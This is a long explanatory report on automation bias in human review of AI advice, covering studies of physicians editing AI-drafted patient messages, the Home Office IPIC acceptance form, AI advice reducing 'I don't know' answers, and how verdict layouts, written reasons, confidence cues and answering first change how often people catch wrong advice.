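Accepting pre-filled text takes one click, while correcting it takes reading, thinking and typing. Doctors now face this choice when software drafts replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages, all with AI-written drafts. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

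On average, the 20 physicians failed to fix two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed them all. At least 13 physicians missed the problem in each draft. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

If that range describes the four drafts separately, seven to nine physicians sent each one unedited. Since 13 to 15 failed to correct the error in each draft, four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that logs edits as proof of review would therefore have counted many of these uncorrected drafts as properly reviewed.

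The simulation had no group writing replies from scratch, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure the harm done by the drafts. Without a draft, a physician is unlikely to make the same false statement but could easily forget the same warning. Of the physicians in the simulation, 95% called the drafts helpful and 90% called them trustworthy, which fits the earlier evidence that users' ratings are a poor guide to whether they are catching errors.

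#### How closely the final messages follow the drafts

*The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023) compares replies written with and without drafts. Six cancer specialists each answered 26 invented patient messages. They then edited GPT-4 drafts for 26 new messages, without knowing who or what had written the drafts.

| | Written by hand | GPT-4 draft | Edited draft |
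|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 34 words | 169 words | 160 words |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 67 | 45 | 46 |

The edited replies also resembled the drafts in content. The researchers sorted what each reply said into ten categories, such as education about the illness or an instruction to come in. They found no significant difference between edited replies and drafts, while replies written without a draft differed clearly from both. Doctors writing without a draft more often told the patient to come in or said what they themselves would do next. Those who edited drafts kept the drafts' long explanations and self-care advice.

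Chen and colleagues measured how far doctors agreed on the 56 messages that two of them had answered. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, replies the doctors wrote themselves scored 0.10 and edited drafts scored 0.52. More consistent advice may be good for patients, but, as with the analysts in the Anthropic trial, the doctors who edited drafts did not reach their matching answers independently.

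These results don't prove that the edited replies were worse, since a patient may be better off with 160 informative words than with 34 hurried ones. The doctors considered 58% of the drafts acceptable as they stood, and they edited more heavily when they thought a draft could cause harm. They believed that 12 of the 156 drafts (8%) could lead to severe harm or death if sent unedited. The shift away from direct action should still worry a hospital, because a reply may explain a symptom well without telling the patient to come in. The comparison is also limited because it included only six doctors, all of whom wrote by hand first and edited drafts second, with different messages each time.

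Chen and colleagues propose monitoring the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the draft into the final message. It is easy to calculate, and a steady fall could be an early warning that people have stopped reading the drafts. But for any one message, it is a poor measure of how much the changes matter. Changing "you should not stop the tablets" to "you should stop the tablets" gives an edit distance of only four, counting the space, while making a greeting friendlier can easily give one of 30.

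Reports from working hospitals differ from the simulation. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts, nearly all the drafts they did use needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent. In the simulation, physicians had to deal with a draft for every message, whereas doctors in a real clinic can ignore the draft and write their own reply. The simulated miss rate therefore applies, at most, to the drafts that doctors choose to use. Frequent editing does not prove that doctors removed the errors from those drafts, and the miss rate would matter more if better drafts or pressure from managers made their use routine.

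### Reasons required only for rejection

Organisations often ask staff to explain why they overrode a tool but not why they followed it. This is a sensible way for developers to learn where the tool goes wrong, but it makes more work for staff who disagree with it. If explaining a rejection takes 40 seconds, an official who handles 200 recommendations a day and rejects 20 of them spends about 13 minutes on explanations. A colleague who rejects two spends just over a minute.

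The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, appears to use a form that favours acceptance. Its tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which action an official should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials and other documents through freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one.

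The main official account is in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator that handles disputes over such requests. It quotes the Home Office as stating that:

- a member of staff considers each recommendation and accepts or rejects it
- there are no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject
- the department encourages staff to reject a recommendation if the action is not appropriate
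- accepting does not itself start the action, because staff must still enter it in a separate casework system
- the tool does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail

The regulator accepted this account. Privacy International disputes that the tool's role is this narrow, citing training materials that mention bail conditions and the return of migrants to other countries.

The official statements are compatible with the unequal form, because a department can encourage rejection in its guidance and still make it the slower option on the screen. Even without a target for acceptances, officials can face pressure from a backlog, which Privacy International thinks will lead them to rubber-stamp. The second step in the casework system does give officials another chance to notice a mistake, though they may treat this step as copying out a decision already made.

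The effect of requiring an explanation for rejecting a recommendation depends on what counts as an explanation. Ticking one reason in a list takes a few seconds, but having to write a paragraph could deter anyone with a queue of cases from rejecting. When an official accepts a recommendation without recording a reason, a person who wants to challenge the result has nothing to examine. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International in connection with its complaint to the regulator say that this sometimes happens.

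Privacy International infers the pressure to accept from the design of the form and offers no acceptance rates. Measuring automation bias would require the share of wrong recommendations that officials accept. The ICO notice mentions an annual check in which the Home Office draws a random sample of data from a rule. This check may reveal faults in the rule, but it does not measure whether officials catch them.

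Requiring a reason for every answer would equalise the effort of accepting and rejecting a recommendation, but officials might just repeat the tool's reasons, as most analysts did in the Anthropic trial. It would be better to ask which document or fact outside the tool's recommendation supports the answer, because officials cannot answer that honestly without having looked at one. If that takes too long in every case, the software could ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, selected before the official answers. Developers would still learn why people disagree, and officials could not avoid the question by accepting the recommendation.

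### Why adding "I don't know" is not enough

A "cannot tell" option spares people from having to guess, but they may hardly use it once the tool has given an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They typed their answers and could always write "I don't know" or leave the box empty.

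Some participants had no AI, while the others could ask for an AI's answer or, in the last experiment, saw it automatically. The researchers chose questions that this AI nearly always got wrong. In the versions with a reward, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing.

| Experiment | Reward for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
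|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | no | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | no | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | no | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of any reward | no | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: as 3, but AI answers shown automatically | no | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% |

The drop is not irrational in itself. Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would fail, and someone who thinks an answer is probably right should give it. With a reliable tool, the same behaviour would replace many "I don't know" responses with right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this case. Newer models they tried got many of the same questions right.

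Without a reward, people with no AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly, although they attempted far more. So the wrong advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right, as well as leading them to answer questions they would have skipped. In the experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence without a reward was 30 out of 100 for people with no AI and 76 for people with it.

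Declining helped participants avoid wrong answers. In the third experiment, the reward led people with no AI to decline more often (41% instead of 32%), while their share of right answers barely changed (27% instead of 28%), so the answers they gave up were mainly wrong. In the fourth experiment, the rewarded group with AI was right on 14% of questions, declined 7% and was wrong on 79%. At 10 cents each, that is an average loss of 6.5 cents per question, compared with 0.7 cents for the rewarded group without AI.

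This evidence concerns an empty text box rather than a visible "cannot tell" button. People might use a button more, because they could see that the organisation accepts doubt as an answer. But as the table shows, people who have just read a fluent answer seldom feel they lack one, and this would still discourage them from using the button.

The reward had no significant effect on declining in the second experiment, which explained the payment rule once at the start. In the third and fourth, a reminder accompanied every question, and the reward raised declining among people with AI by about six percentage points. Reminding users of the consequences of a wrong answer when they make each decision may therefore work better than an instruction during training. The effect was small, though, and people with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

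Requiring a confidence rating may discourage users from selecting "cannot tell". People who had neither AI nor a reward declined to answer 17% of questions in the experiment that asked for confidence, and between 32% and 44% in the others. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the rating encouraged people to guess. They compared separate experiments rather than randomising the rating, so other differences between the experiments may be responsible. A form with both features could skip the confidence question when the user selects "cannot tell".

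What happens after someone chooses "cannot tell" probably matters as much as the button. If choosing it opens a two-page referral form, or if managers count only closed cases, staff will have the same reason to avoid it as to avoid "Reject". The button should send the case to a named second reviewer with no more typing than any other answer. An organisation can find out whether the option works by comparing how often people use it on similar cases with and without the tool's advice. If use falls from 35% without the advice to 1% with it, the tool has replaced the doubt that the option was meant to record.

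### A form rewritten for equal effort

The loan officer's form can be redesigned so that every answer takes three steps: choose a rating, choose the main evidence and submit. The last column of the table gives the direct evidence from the studies above for each change.

| Part of the form | Poor version | Rewritten version | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Do you accept the rating of high risk?" | "What is your rating of this applicant?" | None |
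| Starting position | "Accept" selected | Nothing selected | None |
| Correct value | Needed only after "Reject" | Part of every answer | Partial: Beck and colleagues removed the field for rejections but did not add it for acceptances |
| Reason | Written explanation, only after "Reject" | One choice from a list of documents in the file, for every rating | None |
| Doubt | No option | "Cannot tell", with a choice of what is missing; the case goes to a second officer | Partial: Marcoccia and colleagues found that freedom to decline was not enough, but tested no button or referral |
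| Letter to the applicant | Refusal already drafted | Software drafts a letter after the officer has chosen a rating, whatever the rating is | None: Chen and colleagues compared drafts with handwriting, not early drafts with late ones |
| Changing the answer | Different time limits | The same time limit for every answer | None |

The new question removes the words "accept" and "reject", so officers take the same steps whether they agree or disagree with the tool. A designer should confirm this by timing a few officers on each route, because the same number of clicks can take different amounts of work. An officer who agrees can copy "high risk" from the screen, while one who disagrees has to work out what the rating should be. No form can remove that difference entirely, but splitting the work, as Beck and colleagues suggest, comes closest, since the first officer would only have to judge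 whether the rating is wrong.

The new form will also take longer. If choosing the evidence adds ten seconds per case, 200 cases a day will take about 33 minutes longer. Asking for it in a random tenth of cases would reduce that to about three minutes.

Making rejection easier will not necessarily improve accuracy. If the loan officer's tool is nearly always right, the rewritten form could increase total mistakes because officers may overturn more correct ratings. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues did the same when rejecting took no extra work.

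## How the layout of the advice changes what users accept

Whether a loan officer notices a wrong rating depends more on the layout of the advice than on equal effort for every answer, which does not help. The scoring system could display its advice in four ways, each of which gives the officer a different task.

| Layout | What the officer sees | What the officer must do to detect an error |
|---|---|---|
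| Verdict only | "High risk" | Assess the whole file and compare the result with the verdict |
| Verdict with reasons | "High risk, because monthly income varies widely" | Check that the reason is true, that it supports the verdict and that it leaves out nothing important |
| Verdict with confidence | "High risk, 70% sure" | Decide whether a 30% chance of error justifies assessing the file, then assess it |
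| Evidence for and against | Varying income counts towards high risk, and ten years without a missed payment count towards low risk | Weigh the evidence and look for facts that the tool has left out or weighted badly |

The reason a tool gives for its advice can be true and still mislead. Suppose a lending tool cites an applicant's variable income. If the applicant does gig work, which is under-represented in the tool's data, the income does vary, but that may be a poor guide to whether this applicant will repay. A loan officer who checks only that the income varies will accept the advice even when it is wrong.

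### Five versions of the same tool

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared several of these layouts. In the study, 290 members of the public in the UK judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some sets included words that suggested a theme that wasn't there. The tool showed answers generated in advance with GPT-4, and 70% of them were correct. Each person did ten practice puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without it.

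The researchers randomly assigned people to five conditions and used signal detection theory to calculate their evidence thresholds. A negative change in threshold means people needed less evidence to answer that the theme was present.

| Condition | Change in threshold compared with no assistance |
|---|---|
| No assistance | – |
| Verdict only | −0.19 |
| Verdict with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
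| Verdict with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty, no verdict | −0.09 (not significant) |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. People took longest without a verdict (48.5 seconds per puzzle) and were fastest with only a verdict (28.9 seconds). Over 200 cases a day, that difference would add up to more than an hour.

Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias because it did not show in accuracy. They give the example of a forensic analyst who needs less evidence to name a suspect and so risks more false accusations. But lowering a very strict threshold can also raise accuracy, and the baseline in their analysis was very strict at 1.16 (0 is neutral). For someone with a sensitivity of 1, when half the puzzles contain the theme, lowering the threshold from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of themes they find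 from 25% to 37% and their false alarm rate from 5% to 9%. Their accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%.

A very strict person who sensibly treats the tool's "yes" as extra evidence will also say yes more often. But good use of the advice should make people better at telling the two kinds of puzzle apart, and Benk and Miller found no significant effect of layout on this sensitivity. That finding is a better reason for concern than the lower threshold alone.

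The experiment is stronger evidence against adding an explanation to a verdict than against the verdict itself. The thresholds for the verdict-only and no-verdict layouts differ by only 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the true difference could be close to zero. People who saw a verdict, with or without an explanation, also lowered their thresholds between practice and test, while the no-verdict and unassisted groups did not. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but did not change the threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect people from the shift, though their participants were not professionals.

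### Does removing the verdict improve decisions?

Miller proposed the layout without a verdict in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The tool provides evidence for and against each option, and the user decides. Miller accepts that verdicts may still be best in some settings, such as decisions at scale.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a tool for judging whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. It gave each feature of the house, such as its age, a score for each option:

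weight of evidence = log (chance of the feature if the option is right ÷ chance of the feature if it is wrong)

If old houses are three times as common among low-priced houses as among the rest, a house's old age has a positive weight for "low". People who saw the weights for all three options without a verdict made more accurate decisions than people who saw a verdict and the evidence for it. They followed wrong advice less often but slightly more often failed to benefit from right advice.

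A tool that hides its verdict but shows its weights still influences the user. When all the options are equally likely at the start, the tool's verdict is the option with the largest total weight, so a user who adds up the weights will reach that verdict even when it is wrong. To detect the error, the user has to question the weights or use information the tool lacks.

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found no significant improvement from a similar layout. Participants estimated whether each of four people earned more than the median income, using 20 personal characteristics. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, they had to click to see the evidence for and against, and they engaged with it only superficially. Twenty characteristics are harder to weigh than the six house features in Le and colleagues' experiment, and the extra click may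 also have discouraged people.

Professionals may also make better decisions when a tool gives a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians decided under time pressure whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Compared with no support, a summary of the patient's information did not significantly improve their decisions, but a summary followed by a recommendation did. It multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.8, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. Neither display slowed the clinicians down. The difference in accuracy between the two displays was not significant, so the experiment does not prove that the recommendation caused the improvement.

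The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already chosen an answer. Clinicians corrected a wrong answer 15 times after a correct recommendation, and changed a right answer to a wrong one only twice after an incorrect recommendation. Showing the recommendation at the start might have done more harm, which is a reason to consider delaying advice.

### How written reasons make wrong advice more convincing

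If the tool does give a verdict, adding reasons seems an obvious safeguard, because a bad reason should expose a bad verdict. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested this with 47 trained tutors and 48 other people. The participants judged whether a tutor's praise of a student met guidelines for effective praise, for instance by crediting effort rather than ability. They each worked through 20 examples with each of five displays, and the tool's verdict was wrong on four of every 20. Combining the two groups gives these averages:

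| Display | Errors when the tool was wrong | Errors when the tool was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (same mix of cases) | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| Verdict only | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Verdict with written reasons | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Verdict with both | 78% | 12% | 75% |

Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. Highlighting had no significant effect on either, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. People spent 10 to 13 seconds on each example with either kind of explanation, compared with 6 or 7 seconds with a verdict only.

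Most of the harm from wrong advice came from the verdict, which raised the error rate on those cases from 53% to 71%. Adding reasons raised it by about six more points. In 100 cases with 20 wrong verdicts, adding reasons would lead users to accept about 1.3 more errors and reject good advice about 2.7 fewer times. If those differences are real, reasons would do net harm only where accepting an error is more than about twice as serious as rejecting good advice.

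Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a similar trade-off in an experiment on skin conditions. The experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, involved nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians. Written AI explanations gave laypeople their largest gain in accuracy when the tool was right (about 13%) and their largest loss when it was wrong (about 21%). Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was wrong and the explanation convincing, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as further evidence that the advice is right.

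Longer explanations may worsen automation bias. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### When reasons help people catch errors

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, drawing a line along the tool's route reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard. Giving the same route in words ("left, up, right") did no better than giving a verdict alone, because people had to trace each step themselves. In another version, the line turned blue where the route passed through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, so at least in a small test, people can avoid over-reliance completely when the error is obvious.

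*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only if they help the user verify the answer, and that an accurate account of how the tool reached its verdict usually doesn't. Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and the tool together outperformed both people alone and the tool alone. In the other 24, the combination either did not outperform both or did equally well without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, which may have influenced their choices.

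Giving reasons for a verdict reduces over-reliance when checking the reasons is much less work than solving the case and is enough to show whether the verdict is right. Otherwise, the reasons may only make the verdict more convincing. For example, someone who reads that a tutor's praise "credits the student's effort" still has to decide whether it does, which is much the same task as judging the praise without the reason.

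In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of reason can work well on one task and not on another. They gave students visual pattern puzzles or written logic questions from a law school admission test. The tool gave wrong answers to four of every ten problems. The table shows how often students rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

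| Display | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with AI-written reasons | 16% | 48% |
| Verdict with probabilities for each answer | 38% | 35% |

On the logic questions, students who saw only a verdict corrected 28% of the tool's errors. AI-written reasons raised overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the tool's own 60%. A reader can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. However, the two tasks also used different AI models, each group had only 20 students, and the differences on the visual puzzles were not significant. Even with the best display, students left more than half of the tool's errors uncorrected.

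A loan officer can quickly check a reason such as "missed payment in March, page 4 of the bank statement" by opening the page. A reason such as "payment history contributed 30% of the score" describes how the system works but gives the officer nothing to check in the file. When the advice is a prediction, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan next year, checking the reasons can expose factual mistakes but can't confirm the verdict, because nobody can know the outcome yet.

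### What a confidence figure adds

A confidence figure helps users decide which cases to check, but it does not make an error easier to see. It helps only if the figure is lower when the tool is wrong. Ideally the figure is calibrated, meaning the tool is right in about 70% of the cases where it displays 70%.

In the study by Cohen and colleagues, the model often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer on the logic questions. Students who saw its probabilities were right 47% of the time, about the same as those who saw only its answer.

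People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only an AI's confidence score and predicted whether its answer was right. They improved over repeated trials, even when the researchers had reversed the scale so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But interpreting the score was their only task, so the result may not apply to a loan officer, who has a whole file to consider and may not find out for months whether a rating was right.

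A confidence figure may also have little effect on what people do. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, and the effect of the confidence figure depended on the quality of the explanation. Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it did not change how confident people were in their decisions or how much they thought they relied on the AI.

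### A warning cue that does not need the right answer

If a tool's own confidence is unreliable, other models can judge its advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the randomised trial mentioned earlier, tested this in 2026 with 72 AI-trained physicians. Three of the six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations they could consult contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without limiting their choices. It had two parts:

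- a figure at the top of the panel for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests
- a percentage and a traffic light for the recommendation in that case

According to the trial's registry entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average of the ratings set the color of the traffic light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80% and the three ratings were 90%, 85% and 50%, the average would be 75% and the light would be red.

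Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial in Pakistan, planting errors in half the cases lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudge may recover roughly half of such a loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the confidence interval includes much smaller benefits.

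The physicians received both parts together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. Other studies offer some support for each. In *Check the box!* (2023), a study of personnel selection, people who had read about possible system errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly. But in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who took part in a trust-calibration exercise were no more accurate than others. The researchers suggest this may be partly because nothing warned physicians when they trusted the AI too much.

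#### Could a working tool produce the same cue?

A tool in actual use could produce both parts of the nudge, because neither requires knowing the right diagnosis. The accuracy figure comes from past tests, and the traffic light requires only the case, the recommendation and three models to rate the recommendation.

The traffic light would probably be less reliable in practice, though. The researchers planted the errors in the trial, so the three models were judging mistakes they had not made. In a clinic, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, so GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models might share the misunderstandings behind them.

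Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and the light is red for nine of its 90 correct recommendations.

| Wrong recommendations with a red light | Red lights in total | Share of red lights that are correct warnings | Errors without a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 15 | 40% | 4 |
| 2 of 10 | 11 | 18% | 8 |

In the top row, a physician who carefully checks 15 cases could catch six of the ten errors. In the bottom row, most errors have no red light, and physicians may check those cases less carefully than they would without any cue. Before introducing a traffic light, a hospital should run it on past cases with known diagnoses and count how many of the tool's real errors turn it red.

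### Choosing a layout

The best layout depends on how much work the advice takes to check, how much time users have and how much harm a missed error would do. None of the experiments above varied all three, so the table gives starting points for a test.

| Work needed to check the advice | Time available | Harm from a missed error | Layout to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Any | Any | Verdict with a link to the fact that would prove it right or wrong |
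| Much | Plenty | High | Evidence for and against every option, already open on the screen, with no verdict |
| Much | Plenty | Low | Verdict with a calibrated confidence figure, so that users check the doubtful cases |
| Much | Little | High | Verdict with a tested warning cue, and a second reviewer for the cases it flags |
| Much | Little | Low | Verdict only, with regular checks on a random sample |
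| More than this user can do | Any | High | No layout is enough; send the case to someone who can check it |

Results are most mixed for the layout without a verdict, so a designer who chooses it should compare it with one that shows the verdict after the evidence, as in the trauma experiment. The version with a verdict may be safer if rejecting good advice is as harmful as accepting bad advice, as it may be when a child needs a transfusion.

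## Asking for an unaided answer before showing the advice

A designer can also leave the advice as it is and have users record their own answer before they see it (the unaided-first order). Users who have already weighed the evidence may be less likely to follow wrong advice, but they may also be less likely to accept good advice when their own answer is wrong. In most experiments, answering first has changed which mistakes people make without clearly reducing the total.

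### The procedure for one case

Suppose a radiologist reads scans with a tool that judges whether each one shows a tumour.

1. View the evidence. The screen shows the scan and the patient's history. It must also hide anything that gives the verdict away, such as an outline around a suspicious area or a place at the top of an urgent queue.
2. Commit to an answer. The radiologist chooses "tumour", "no tumour" or "cannot tell" and rates their confidence.
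3. See the advice. The verdict appears beside the first answer.
4. Resolve any disagreement. The radiologist keeps or changes the answer and names the finding that decided it. If the doubt remains, the scan goes to a colleague.

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, followed nearly this procedure with 96 physicians and ten written cases. Each physician entered a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician moved on to the next case. If not, the physician could revise their diagnosis and rate their confidence again.

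The software should store the user's answers and confidence ratings from before and after the advice, the time spent before the advice appeared, the advice exactly as displayed, and the user's reason for keeping or changing a first answer that differed from the advice. A hospital can use these records to calculate the switching rates described earlier, although the first answer is used to measure automation bias and is also part of the treatment meant to reduce it.

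The software should lock the record of the first answer but let the radiologist change the decision. If radiologists can overwrite their first answer after seeing the software's verdict, the record will make deference look like independent agreement. They may also worry that a wrong first answer will count against them, which gives them a reason to defend it. A hospital can reduce that worry by promising to judge them only on their final answers.

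#### Placeholder answers

The easiest way to defeat the procedure is to enter any answer that makes the advice appear. Suppose 30 of 100 scans show a tumour, and a hurried radiologist enters "no tumour" every time and then adopts the tool's verdict. The tool finds 27 of the tumours and wrongly flags seven healthy scans. The radiologist's recorded accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, with 34 changed answers, 27 of them corrections. This looks like a competent reader making good use of a tool, but the radiologist's first answers missed all 30 tumours. A tester should therefore check first answers separately for cases with and without the condition, and look for implausibly short reading times.

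Some paid volunteers take shortcuts even when supervised. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) asked 43 clinicians to diagnose cases alone and then give their answers to an AI tool for comparison. Six did not always follow the instructions, and some of these pasted in only the case description, without their own answers. Excluding the six raised the average time per case from 688 to 723 seconds, so they had probably worked faster than the others.

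Users have less reason to enter a placeholder answer if the first answer takes only a click or two and the software asks for it only where it is likely to help. The software could instead make users wait for the advice without asking for an answer, but they can spend the wait on something else.

### The 2021 experiment on forcing people to think

The idea of interrupting a quick judgement comes from medicine, where it is called cognitive forcing and includes checklists and diagnostic pauses. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely examine each of an AI's explanations and instead form a general impression of its competence.

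The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In the ordinary versions, its advice and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, participants saw the advice only after answering alone, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, depending on the version. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

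| Questions | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

With forcing, people followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions instead of 64%, and they answered more than three times as many of those questions correctly. They still did much worse than people with no AI. The last row, which Buçinca and colleagues do not report, suggests that forcing also lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain.

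The figures do not measure the effect of answering first by itself, because the researchers pooled the three forcing versions for their main comparison. They found no significant differences among the three versions.

Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to compare people who enjoy effortful thinking with those who enjoy it less. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing raised success when the advice was wrong from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second. Only the first increase was significant, so they warn that forcing may widen the gap between the groups. That warning depends on the full task, because both groups improved by similar amounts in choosing which ingredient to replace, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second.

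Users rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who enjoy effortful thinking trusted these versions less and were less willing to use them often, although they benefited at least as much as other users. When the advice was wrong, people tended to do worst with the versions they trusted and preferred most.

### Veterinary radiologists who answered first

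*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the unaided-first order on its own, with professionals. The researchers selected 24 veterinary radiologists at the company Mars, which was considering both orders for its own use. One group saw each X-ray together with the AI's estimates and confidence. The other recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing the estimates. The researchers balanced the groups for years of experience and previous work labelling X-rays for AI training.

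Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they required more evidence before accepting the advice. They also found the AI less useful, but answering first did not make them slower.

When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. This could weaken the last step of the procedure, because another opinion is most useful when there is a disagreement. People who have committed to an answer may feel that the matter is settled. A hospital could make referral the default for serious disagreements instead of leaving the decision to the person whose answer is in question.

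### What happens once people see the wrong advice

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report two simulated-court experiments that show how easily a tester can overstate the benefit of answering first. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or modify it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to a report the paper cites.

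In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also gave an assessment, which contradicted the statements in the third case. Half the participants judged each case themselves and then confirmed or modified the AI's assessment. The others did these steps in the opposite order. The table shows how many were right in the third case.

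| Answer | Judged alone first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with the AI's assessment off the screen | 66% | 37% |
| Decision to confirm or modify the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

Those who judged first had not yet seen the wrong assessment, so the 29-point gap in the top row shows that the assessment did harm, not that judging first protects people. After they saw it, their accuracy fell from 66% to 43%, and the remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

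Of the 74 people who judged first, only ten ended with the AI's wrong answer, while 32 ended with the right one and 32 with "medium". The wrong advice made many people unsure without persuading them. A tester who counted only agreement with the AI would have missed most of this harm.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases with clearer evidence, three of which had wrong AI assessments. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who had not yet seen its assessment and 28 among those who had. But the order made no difference when people confirmed or modified the assessment. About 31% of those who had rated guilt before seeing the assessment and 30% of the others were right in all three cases with wrong advice.

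Agudo and colleagues conclude that people should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and someone else should settle disagreements. The experiments support the need for an independent decision more than the benefit of judging first, because most people did not keep their right answers in all three cases after seeing the advice.

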